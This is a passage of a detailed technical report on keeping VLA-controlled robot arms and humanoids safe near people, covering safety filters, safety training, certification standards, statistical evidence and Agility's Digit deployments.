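VLPSA does account for changes in h over time, and it updates faster. Wilkinson and colleagues ran it on a Franka FR3 arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The system updated the map and h 40 times a second, and the filter corrected commands 150 times a second, while the policy produced new action chunks ten times a second. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way as the robot put a banana in a bowl. The robot finished the task twice, and h stayed positive throughout.

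A map with 1-centimetre cells across the full 2.4-metre workspace took 262 milliseconds to process, during which a hand could move 42 centimetres. Wilkinson and colleagues cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds by using coarser 3-centimetre cells for the whole workspace and 1-centimetre cells only around the task. They acknowledge that an obstacle can still move too fast for the map or the motors. The trial shows that the method can work around a person, but it gives no failure rate.

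A filter that enforces distance can't keep a handover safe. It has to exempt any object the robot is meant to touch, and VLPSA does this by clearing those objects from its map. In a handover, it would have to clear the receiving hand, the body part most likely to be hit. Agarwal notes that tasks involving contact with the hazard need other kinds of constraint. In 2020, Ferraguti and colleagues published one option, a barrier function that caps the robot's speed according to its distance from the person, so that any contact stays within the force limits.

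### Building the ISO distance rule into the filter

A margin based on the current distance ignores how far the robot will travel before it stops. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, base h on the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began an emergency stop now:

h = predicted minimum distance − 0.25 m

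They assume a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and braking at 2.5 m/s². A robot approaching a still hand at 1.0 m/s would travel 0.35 metres before stopping. If the hand is 0.6 metres away, the predicted minimum distance is 0.25 metres and h is already zero, although the current distance seems safe. The prediction also uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, so the robot doesn't have to assume everyone nearby is walking straight toward it.

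That makes the robot much more productive. In a simulation of just over four hours with recorded human movement, a robot with a conventional speed and separation monitor completed 41 rounds of a pick-and-place job and averaged 15% of its planned speed. With the new controller, which let it slow down along its path and deviate slightly, the robot completed 789 rounds at 81% of planned speed. With no limit on how far it could deviate, it completed 994 rounds but reached only 63% of its planned positions and swung into the worker's space.

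Parma and colleagues also tested the controller on a real UR10e arm, using a camera to locate 18 points on the person's body and a radar to cross-check the person's position. Sometimes h was negative while the arm was still moving toward the person, because the person had moved faster than the arm could reverse. The arm was already braking or turning away, but a strict assessor would probably count those moments as breaches of the required distance. Certifiers would have to decide whether this kind of software can earn a performance level.

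The robot followed fixed paths rather than the output of a VLA, but the approach looks well suited to VLAs. Slowing down a VLA's action chunk would preserve the shape of the planned movement, so the arm would be less likely to end up in unfamiliar positions.

### Correcting the motion while the model generates it

The filters described so far change a movement after the policy has produced it. A VLA that uses flow matching builds each chunk of actions from noise over several passes, so software can also correct the chunk between passes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) does this with π0.5, which builds a chunk of ten actions over ten passes.

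After each pass, the software adds up the planned velocities to predict where the gripper will be at each of the ten moments, then checks the barrier condition from each moment to the next. If the condition fails anywhere, the software finds the smallest change to the velocities that satisfies it. The model continues from the corrected chunk, so later passes can adapt the rest of the movement. The robot starts to steer around an obstacle up to half a second ahead, instead of swerving at the last moment.

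On SafeLIBERO, when both methods controlled only the gripper's position, not its rotation, this guidance avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks, while AEGIS avoided collisions in 77.9% and completed 68.1%. The difference in task success was largest on long tasks, at 76.8% compared with 43.8%. This fits the idea that late corrections push the policy into unfamiliar positions and that the effect adds up over a long task.

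The comparison gives guidance an advantage, however, because English and colleagues took the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS scores match Hu and colleagues' published results, which relied on camera images. Some of the five-point lead in avoiding collisions may therefore come from more accurate obstacle positions. The guidance also protects only the gripper, and episodes took 14% more steps on average.

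Guidance has a more basic limit near people, because it can't correct a chunk of actions that the robot is already carrying out. Wilkinson and colleagues give this as their reason for filtering individual commands. A robot could use guidance to plan around a hand that is already there and a fast filter to react to one that appears suddenly.

### A model that detects danger may not choose a safe action

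Another idea is to generate several possible movements, predict what each would do, and carry out the safest. The predictions come from a world model, meaning any model that forecasts the result of an action. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested how good such a model has to be, using limits close to those in SafeVLA-Bench.

Bolla began with a world model that was an exact copy of the simulation. When the policy's first action was going to break a limit, the software compared up to 15 alternatives and ran the one with the fewest violations. If all of them were unsafe, it also checked simple escape movements, such as lifting the gripper. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO and a harder version of it. For π0.5 on LIBERO's long tasks, it rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%.

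The learned models did much worse. Bolla trained several neural networks to predict whether a movement would break a limit within half a second, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dangerous case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks given the proposed movement as input scored between 0.778 and 0.864 across all situations, but only 0.551 to 0.560 when ranking 16 possible movements from the same starting point.

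Another network, given only the scene and not the proposed movement, also scored 0.864, which explains the gap. A gripper surrounded by glasses is in a dangerous situation whatever it does next, so a network can score well just by recognising the glasses. That would be enough to slow or stop a robot, but not to decide whether it should go left or right.

Choosing among alternatives also requires knowing precisely where objects are. When Bolla added a typical error of 3.2 millimetres to the simulator's exact object positions, 70% of the safety gain disappeared on one group of tasks and 34% on another. The camera systems described so far cannot locate a moving hand nearly that precisely. Simulating the alternatives took 5 to 8 seconds, but the robot had only a quarter of a second between decisions.

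The learned networks might improve with better data, because only 1,641 of their 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe options. But even perfect ranking can't help when every option is unsafe. On one group of tasks, in 43% of the cases where π0.5's first choice was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives was safe either. The escape movements recovered most of the safety gain for π0.5 without any ranking. Near people, developers should therefore use a learned danger detector to trigger a prepared response, such as braking, rather than to choose a path past someone's hand.

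### Training the policy to avoid harm

Training can address dangers that are hard to express as a distance, such as leaving a knife on the edge of a table. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a mobile robot in simulated homes to find objects, pick them up, or do both. (SafeVLA-Bench is a separate project.) Each time the robot broke a safety rule, it added 1 to its penalty score. The rules covered getting stuck in corners, hitting things that had gone out of view, damaging fragile items, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

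The method, constrained learning, maximises task reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In practice, it minimises

−reward + λ × cost

During training, the multiplier λ, which sets the weight on safety, rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost incurred by a policy trained only to complete tasks.

| Task | Average cost, trained only for the task | Average cost, with safety training | Success, trained only for the task | Success, with safety training |
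|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find and pick up an object | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 83.6%. The safety-trained policy also remained safer when the robot failed. On tasks designed to be impossible, its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the ordinary policy. A robot that keeps pushing when it can't complete a task is more dangerous to people nearby than one that stops. Changes of colour, lighting and material raised the cost only moderately.

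The trained robot still broke about eight rules per episode on the hardest task. The method allows this because it limits the average cost, so it can't rule out a severe violation in any particular episode. Every violation also has a cost of 1, so nudging a vase counts as much as touching a stove. None of the rules concerned people. The team also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot and reported that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but gave no collision rate.

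Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, try to fix the problem with averages. They train a second network to estimate the worst safety margin that lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can from its current position:

V = the highest value, over all possible behaviours, of the smallest future margin

If V is positive, the robot can still stay safe, and training rewards only progress on the task. If V is negative, training rewards only getting back to safety. The policy therefore doesn't have to trade safety against progress at every step.

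In simulation, this improved on SafeVLA's method. On the hardest household task, the average cost fell from 9.0 to 5.5, and the share of episodes completed without a violation rose from 34% to 49%. In a test where a Franka arm had to reach past a cylinder, the cost fell from 13.4 to 3.5, and the share completed without a violation rose from 34% to 45%. The best of these policies still failed or broke a rule in about half of the episodes.

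The safety scores used in training came from a VLM that estimated things like the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images, which such models are weak at. Tayal and Nambi corrected the scores using a record of whether anything unsafe had happened in each episode, but they say the VLM's limited ability constrains their results. They haven't yet tried the method on a physical robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains a VLA on safety costs predicted by a video world model. This approach would be vulnerable to the ranking problem if the predictions couldn't distinguish between actions.

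Safety training and filters work well together in principle. A trained policy should need fewer corrections, and a filter can enforce a limit that the policy has learned imperfectly. The filter deserves more trust for keeping the robot away from a person's body, because an engineer can state its limit in metres and check whether the robot kept to it.

### How a proof and a 91.2% score can both be true

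Hu and colleagues correctly prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle under certain conditions, but their robot hit obstacles in almost a third of episodes. The proof shows that h can't fall below zero if it starts positive and every command satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh. It also shows that a positive h means no contact, provided that the software has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper.

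Near a person, a proof like this depends on three main assumptions:

- **The sensors locate the whole person correctly.** Hu and colleagues blame most of AEGIS's remaining collisions on naming the wrong object, locating it badly, or trimming away too many of the depth readings that show its shape. In 6 of 624 episodes, Agarwal's VLM gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object.
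- **The robot moves as the model of it predicts.** The VLPSA proof requires the arm to follow the commanded joint speeds closely. A worn joint or a heavy load could break that assumption, and an object that slips in the gripper no longer has the position that the software assigns to it. Parts left out of the model, such as the elbow in Agarwal's filter, have no protection at all.
- **The robot can brake or retreat hard enough.** The proof assumes that a safe command exists. For the hand approaching at 1.6 m/s, none did.

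The proof doesn't show how likely these assumptions are to hold. If they hold in nine episodes out of ten, a filter with a correct proof could still collide in the tenth. The 91.2% for VLPSA reflects both the proof and how often its assumptions held. Wilkinson and colleagues trace the remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors missed, held objects that slipped, and a quirk in how the simulator handles contact. A real workshop wouldn't have the simulator's quirk, but it would add noisy sensors, loose sleeves and people who block the camera's view.

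Even a perfect score would cover only the stated margin, not other dangers such as dropped tools.

The assumptions will sometimes fail, so the fallback matters. When Agarwal's filter finds no safe command, it lets the policy's original command through, which is acceptable in an experiment with bottles but not near people. Parma's controller instead brakes as hard as it can. Robots near people should do the same, and should have a separate protective stop in case someone is missing from the filter's map.

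## What can be certified when the controller is learned

An assessor can't verify the behaviour of a vision-language-action (VLA) model by inspecting it, and benchmark scores don't measure how often it will fail in use. Manufacturers usually avoid the problem by leaving the model out of the safety case, which is the documented argument that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. They assume the model might issue any command at any moment, and ask the assessor to approve a separate layer that limits the robot's speed and force and keeps it far enough from people.

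### Leaving the model out of the safety case

Ordinary factory robots already work this way. The program that moves the arm has no performance level (PL), and a programmer who mistypes a coordinate can send the arm toward the operator. The scanner and the stop circuit protect the operator, so only they need a rating.

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment from safety functions that contain AI. A laser scanner that stops a VLA-driven arm is the first kind. If a neural network detects the person and triggers the stop, the AI is part of the safety function, and the assessor has to evaluate it.

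A new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn that guidance into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a companion to existing functional safety standards. Designers start by giving the AI one of six usage levels. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes the scale as running from level A1, for AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system, to level D, for AI that can't affect the safety function because designers have segregated it and controlled its behaviour well enough. The designers of the hydrogen system chose level D and relied on established safety measures, because the AI's predictions only help operators understand the situation and a conventional shutdown system works independently.

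A VLA behind a laser scanner resembles the hydrogen model, except that the VLA moves an arm that could hit people, while the hydrogen model only informs them. To argue for level D, a developer would have to show that the VLA can't change the scanner's field, the speed limit or the stop signal. A planner that raises the speed limit whenever it classifies the room as empty would not meet this requirement.

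Suppose a VLA controls a fixed arm that sorts parts. A safety controller caps the gripper at 1.0 m/s, and a light curtain 1.02 metres away stops the arm when somebody reaches through, as in the earlier distance example. The assessor needs to know the speed cap, the reaction time, the braking distance in the worst pose with the heaviest load, and the reliability of each safety function. None of these depends on the instruction or on how well the model interprets it, so the distance argument would hold even if the VLA's commands were random.

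That is a strong argument for cooperative work with a fixed arm. Its one obvious gap is that a part released in mid-swing leaves the gripper at up to 1.0 m/s, and stopping the arm won't stop the part. A screen or a rule against heavy and sharp parts would remove most of that risk. The layer also has to be built from rated equipment. A proof alone doesn't qualify a safety filter like those described earlier, because the proof assumes that the sensors have located the person correctly.

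### Where a separate layer falls short

In a handover, the light curtain has to let the hand through, which leaves only the limits on force and speed. An assessor could approve these limits for a known, blunt object, with speed capped at perhaps 0.15 m/s where a hand could be trapped against the bench. The gripper needs a separate rule for letting go, such as opening only when a force sensor detects the person pulling. An engineer can write and test that rule without involving the model.

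Safety is harder to certify when the robot handles sharp objects. An independent layer can limit every movement to the 0.03 m/s calculated earlier for a screwdriver tip, or keep sharp objects out of the gripper.

The layer also fails to protect people from falls, because cutting the power can cause one. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that current humanoids average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and that nearly all have hard shells. A robot of that size releases roughly 500 joules as it topples to the floor. The collision formula given earlier limits the energy that a brief blow to the chest can put into the tissue to about 1.6 joules. Only part of the 500 joules would go into a person underneath, but even 1% would exceed the limit.

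The study, which Prather led for an IEEE group, also considers future humanoids that hold people, for example to help an elderly person out of bed. It places this use beyond the current standard for collaborative work. Even if the robot can stop without losing its balance, stopping may be wrong because it could leave the person hanging halfway out of bed.

When a machine uses a learned model to detect people, the AI is part of the safety function. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift with an AI emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system doesn't recognise the person, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

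The forklift might have had no broken parts. This undermines one of the main tools of functional safety, duplicating a circuit so that one failure doesn't disable the stop. Suppose a detector misses one person in 1,000. Two detectors with unrelated errors would both miss only one in a million, but two copies of the same network would miss the same people, so together they would still miss one in 1,000. Combining a camera with radar should help, although a stack of boxes could hide someone from both.

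### One application, any instruction

ISO 10218 covers applications as well as robots, so a robot needs a new assessment when its task or workspace changes, as Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* explains for the US version of the standard. This is manageable for a robot that tightens the same screws for five years.

A person can give a VLA a new task at any time by speaking to it. A bench with 40 objects, ten places to put them and three positions where a person might stand would already allow 1,200 combinations. Taking 50 force measurements for each, as Bricher and Müller did for their screwdriving arm, would mean 60,000 measurements.

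A better approach is to define the application by its limits, such as "this arm and gripper, moving any of these 40 blunt objects, none over 2 kilograms, above this bench, at no more than this speed". Any instruction that stays within those limits would be part of the approved application. The integrator would measure only the worst cases.

The limits then have to hold whatever the model does. A safety controller can enforce the workspace boundary and speed limit, and joint sensors can detect an excessive load. For the list of objects, locking the knives in a drawer may be the most dependable measure. This is crude, and it fails if a worker leaves a knife on the bench, but it doesn't rely on a vision-language model (VLM) to recognise a blade.

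The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has a similar rule for machines with self-evolving behaviour. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space. Engineers know how to enforce a movement space, but the task is much harder to define because an instruction like "tidy the bench" has no clear boundary.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released HEIS 2026, a set of standards for humanoids and embodied AI, on 28 February. According to Robot Today, HEIS grades the robot itself, giving it an intelligence level from 1 to 5 that it keeps wherever it works. A US integrator would still have to assess the application from scratch. That seems right, because the integrator can learn very little from a high grade about handing over a chisel above a particular bench. But HEIS also covers VLA models and their data,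 from collection through training to use, while ISO 10218 doesn't cover how developers train a model.

### How many hours would be enough

Some developers may hope to avoid these difficulties by running the robot for long enough without hurting anyone. If harmful events happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

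e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A developer therefore needs 3 million hours without a harmful event to show that the rate is below one per million hours. A single event raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 100 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, roughly two shifts.

| Rate to rule out | Hours needed with no event | Hours needed with one event | Time for 100 robots with no event |
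|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 47,000 | 4 weeks |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 470,000 | 9 months |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 4.7 million | 7.5 years |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 47 million | 75 years |

Even if Agility's 65,000 hours included no harmful event, they would rule out only rates of harm above about one event per 22,000 hours. The hours also have to be spent near people, because time behind a fence is no evidence of how safely a robot works next to them. If someone is within reach for a tenth of the shift, collecting 3 million hours of exposure takes 30 million hours of operation.

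PL d, the default for a protective stop, means a rate between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 10 million hours. Three million hours without a dangerous failure would support only the weakest end of that range.

The comparison is useful for scale, but PL d rates a single safety function, not the whole robot. A protective stop can fail without injuring anyone if nobody is near, and a robot whose stop works perfectly can still drop a chisel on somebody's foot. The phrase "a PL d robot" is therefore misleading, and buyers should ask which function has the rating.

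Manufacturers can calculate a stop circuit's failure rate from data on its parts, so they don't have to run it for 3 million hours to earn a Performance Level (PL). Nobody has comparable data for the parts of a neural network, whose errors come mostly from what it learned rather than from wear.

An independent layer makes the statistics more manageable, because an injury requires both a dangerous movement and a failure of the layer. Suppose a policy moves dangerously toward someone once every ten hours, and the layer fails to stop it once in 100,000 such cases. The combined rate is

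0.1 per hour × 0.00001 = 0.000001 per hour, or one per million hours

By the same rule of three, a developer could demonstrate the layer's share with 300,000 successful stops in a row. A test rig that triggers a stop every ten seconds would complete them in 35 days, compared with 7.5 years for the fleet.

Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the failures are unrelated. If the policy and the person detector use the same camera, glare that hides a hand from one may hide it from the other. The policy would then be most likely to move into the people the detector can't see. A laser scanner avoids this problem, which is another reason to keep it even when the cameras are very good.

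### When the model or the workplace changes

Event-free hours count only for the model version that produced them. If the company with 100 robots installs a new model every month, each version runs for about 33,000 hours across the fleet. If they are all event-free, those hours rule out only event rates above one per 11,000 hours, however many years the company keeps replacing the model monthly.

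Small changes in training can greatly change how a policy behaves. Jang and colleagues retrained three policies to hold still. The policies differed only in their random seed, but one held still far more reliably than the others. A developer can't assume that an update with a better success rate is at least as safe as the old version.

The independent layer is most valuable when the model is updated, because the evidence for a light curtain remains valid, provided that nothing else in the safety case relied on the old model. If the risk assessment assumed that the robot hands over objects handle first, or seldom reaches toward people, the integrator has to recheck that assumption. The new model might also need a different computer or lead the robot to pick up heavier objects, either of which would affect the stopping distance.

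Checking whether a policy's behavior has changed takes more trials than developers usually run. With 300 collision-free episodes, a developer can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below 1%. Detecting an increase from 1% to 2% reliably takes about 2,300 episodes with each version, or 38 hours per version at a minute per episode. Developers can spend that much time a few times a year but not every week.

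EU law gives a partial guide to when a change requires a new assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, includes a grace period for high-risk AI systems already on sale when the Act's requirements begin. Manufacturers can keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same, but the full requirements apply after a significant design change. The text doesn't settle whether new model weights count as a significant change. New weights should count, at least where the safety case depends on how the model behaves.

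Researchers have proposed dynamic safety cases, which are safety arguments kept up to date as the machine and its use change. *ARC-2* (2026) cites this work in its proposal for continuous compliance by managing changes, or "deltas". The idea suits VLAs, but someone still has to decide which changes are serious enough to take the robot out of service.

A robot can also become less safe even when nobody updates it. This can happen when someone moves a camera, the company buys different gloves, or workers get used to the robot and start leaning in closer. The safety layer can deteriorate too. Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance, so an integrator should measure that distance at regular intervals.

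A model that keeps learning on site is the hardest to certify because an assessor has no fixed version to examine. For robots that work near people, developers should freeze the model's weights and test each new version elsewhere before the operator installs it. Customers who run a model through an online service should insist on choosing when its version changes.

### The rules in December 2026

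| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EN ISO 10218 | Harmonised in the EU on 7 September 2026 | Industrial robots and their applications |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Machinery, including self-evolving safety components |
| EU AI Act, as it affects machinery | AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in machinery |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Balancing robots at industrial sites |
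| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Committee draft | AI inside and alongside safety functions |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | In force as the US national standard | US adoption of ISO 10218 |
| TR R15.108 | Voluntary US technical report | Hazards of legged and balancing robots |
| HEIS 2026 | Released in China in February 2026 | Humanoids and embodied AI |

Now that EN ISO 10218 is harmonised, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its robot meets the Machinery Directive requirements that the standard covers, as IBF Solutions explains. But the Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive only about four months after the harmonisation, and it adds requirements, including some for self-evolving behaviour.

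Under the Regulation, an outside body has to assess any safety component that has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning and ensures a safety function. A neural network that detects people and triggers the protective stop could be covered, but a VLA behind a conventional safety controller probably would not be, because it doesn't ensure a safety function. The term "self-evolving" doesn't fit well with a network whose weights no longer change after training, and manufacturers will presumably argue that the requirement doesn't apply to theirs.

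Since the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, such as quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

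Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that this followed lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and leaves workers' protections uncertain for two years. The timing is the weaker part of their objection, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then anyway. Their concern about content is stronger, since nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry the requirements over, and a technical standard can't create a protection that the law lacks.

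They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The current text seems to prevent this, since it excludes AI used only for automation or convenience but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Whether a VLA qualifies may therefore depend on the layer around it. If a certified stop contains every dangerous movement, a manufacturer can argue that a VLA failure endangers nobody, though that would be hard to argue for a robot that hands people chisels.

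The Omnibus also allows EU countries to authorise real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery before it goes on sale. The developer has to agree a test plan with the national authority. Such tests could supply evidence about people's behaviour that simulation can't.

The standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is still in development. ISO lists it as a committee draft, and consultation had begun by June 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a July 2025 start and a three-year timeline, which points to publication in mid-2028. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a European version has been under way since January 2026.

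The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, so it doesn't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. Part 1 covers the robot alone, and a later Part 2 will cover applications, where most of the difficulties with handovers arise.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is at a similar stage. The comment period on Part 3, which gives example applications, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. For now, a developer with a learned person detector has guidance but no finished specification.

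The United States adopted the new ISO 10218 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 in October 2025. Robot Today describes TR R15.108 as a bridge until ISO 25785-1 is ready. TR R15.108 gives manufacturers a voluntary method for analysing falls.

### Whether existing functional safety is enough

Many safety engineers see no need for a new kind of evidence. They regard a learned policy as one more unreliable controller, and functional safety has always dealt with those by surrounding them with reliable stops. The hydrogen system follows the same reasoning. This approach also has the practical advantage that the assessor doesn't have to predict what a model with billions of parameters will do.

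For a fixed arm in cooperative work, requiring proof that the vision-language-action (VLA) model itself is safe would add cost but do little to protect a worker who stands behind a properly placed light curtain.

Prather and Keller take the opposite view of humanoids: "Simply extending current safety requirements will not be enough." They want new stability tests and new guidance on physical and psychological interaction, although they accept that existing standards can cover some uses. Their argument is mainly about how humanoids walk and how closely they work with people, and it would apply even to one programmed by hand.

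Road-vehicle standards make a clearer case for new evidence about learning itself. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes three that work together. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where a system such as a camera detector has no fault but still isn't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the AI. The imaginary forklift brake could have passed every check for faults and still needed the other two standards.

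*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes what ISO/PAS 8800 requires of developers. They begin with a safety argument and specific requirements for the AI, then manage the data and build the model to match. They derive the requirements from a definition of the inputs the AI will face, an analysis of its hazards, and weaknesses found in operation.

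A robot developer could do the same for a handover. The requirement might be that the robot never presents a blade first, and the defined inputs might be 12 tools, bare and gloved hands, and the range of lighting in one workshop. The developer would check that the training data covers all of these, then run 3,000 handovers across them, which would take about 50 hours at one a minute. If none went wrong, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000.

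That would be much better evidence than anyone has published for a VLA, but the tools would still need sheaths. In a workshop with 200 handovers a day, an error rate of one in 1,000 would put a blade in front of someone's hand once a week.

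## Where these robots work near people today, and what the injury record shows

Agility's humanoid, Digit, has worked for more than 65,000 hours in customers' warehouses and factories, with a barrier between it and the staff. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports this total, which is Agility's own figure, and nine customer sites, including ones run by GXO Logistics, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm and the parts maker Schaeffler. The hours are good evidence that a humanoid can do paid work, but because the barrier kept people away from Digit, they don't show that it can safely share a room with them.

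### Digit behind its barrier

The jobs are repetitive. At a GXO site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and places them on conveyors. GXO counts more than 100,000 totes moved, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). At a Schaeffler factory, Digit worked behind a plexiglass wall, carrying 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor. The robot could not detect people, so their safety depended on the wall.

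Digit's movements come from a learned model. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes the controller, which Agility trained in simulation. But balancing and lifting are different from interpreting a request. At Flowery Branch, fleet software coordinates each tote handoff, so Digit's working hours there are weak evidence about the safety of a robot that acts on whatever a person asks for.

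Agility Robotics added safety equipment to its Digit robot in stages, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Up to the third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over if it lost contact with the controller. The next version carried its safety controller on board. This programmable logic controller (PLC) is a dedicated industrial computer that can step in when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also added a Category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting power to the motors.

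According to The Robot Report, the PLC provides safety functions that meet performance level (PL) d. But Agility judged that this wasn't enough to protect people nearby, so it kept the barriers. Co-founder Jonathan Hurst gives the reason in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*: "They are balancing all the time — which means they could fall."

The barriers take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't hold 150 robots if each needs a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, the enclosures alone would cover about 2,800 square metres. Agility therefore has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers, and buyers have reason to ask what will replace them.

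### Digit 5

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. The company says the robot can work in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without barriers, and calls this "cooperative safety". That description matches Wise's definition of cooperative work, and it doesn't cover handing anyone a tool.

The new Digit detects people with sensors and software. It can steer around them, stop, or sit down, and it gives visible and audible signals before it moves. It weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to Фокин (2026) in *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми*. That is roughly twice the weight of the earlier Digit, which weighed 143 pounds (about 65 kilograms).

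The extra weight makes sitting down a sensible response. By the rough method that gave 500 joules for an average humanoid, Digit 5 would release about 1,100 joules if it toppled from standing. A robot that is already low would fall a shorter distance. But getting down takes time, and the robot has to keep its balance while it does so. If sitting down took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 metres in that time.

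The public evidence for this behaviour includes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). This is a difficult case and a good one to show, because the robot gets little warning. But one successful take in a company's own video can't establish how often the robot fails, or what it does when the person is carrying a large box that hides their body.

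Chief executive Peggy Johnson made a stronger claim before the launch, which the certification record doesn't yet support. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, she calls cooperative safety a hard problem and adds, "but we have solved it."

The earlier Digit did pass an outside inspection. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* describes a field evaluation at an online retailer's fulfilment site by a laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Inspectors in such evaluations look for mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards. Agility argues that the pass proves Digit is ready for real-world applications, but acknowledges that these evaluations are site-specific. The earlier Digit's pass at one site doesn't cover a heavier robot walking down an open aisle.

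Digit 5's safety depends critically on the system that detects people, which is harder to certify if a learned detector triggers the stop. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that Agility was building this system on IGX Thor, an industrial computer with built-in safety features, and on NVIDIA's Halos Core software. The two companies planned to check Digit's safety software and AI components against functional safety standards in NVIDIA's inspection laboratory before a third party carried out the final certification.

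Agility has since brought in FORT Robotics, an independent safety company. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, and systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. A wall camera could detect someone behind a corner before the robot can, which would help in the situation shown in the video. The pendant would help less there, because a supervisor has to notice the danger first.

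| Part of the system | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard safety controller of the earlier Digit | Meets PL d, by the company's account | The Robot Report |
| Earlier Digit at one fulfilment site | Passed a field evaluation | Agility Robotics |
| NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos software | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting them for certification "readiness" in June 2026 | NVIDIA |
| Digit's new system for detecting people | Third-party certification still to come in June 2026 | NVIDIA |
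| FORT's pendant and outside sensing | Partnership reported in October 2026 | Koetsier |

Фокин reports that Agility plans to give the first customers access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027. Until then, the robot will have no record of use by customers.

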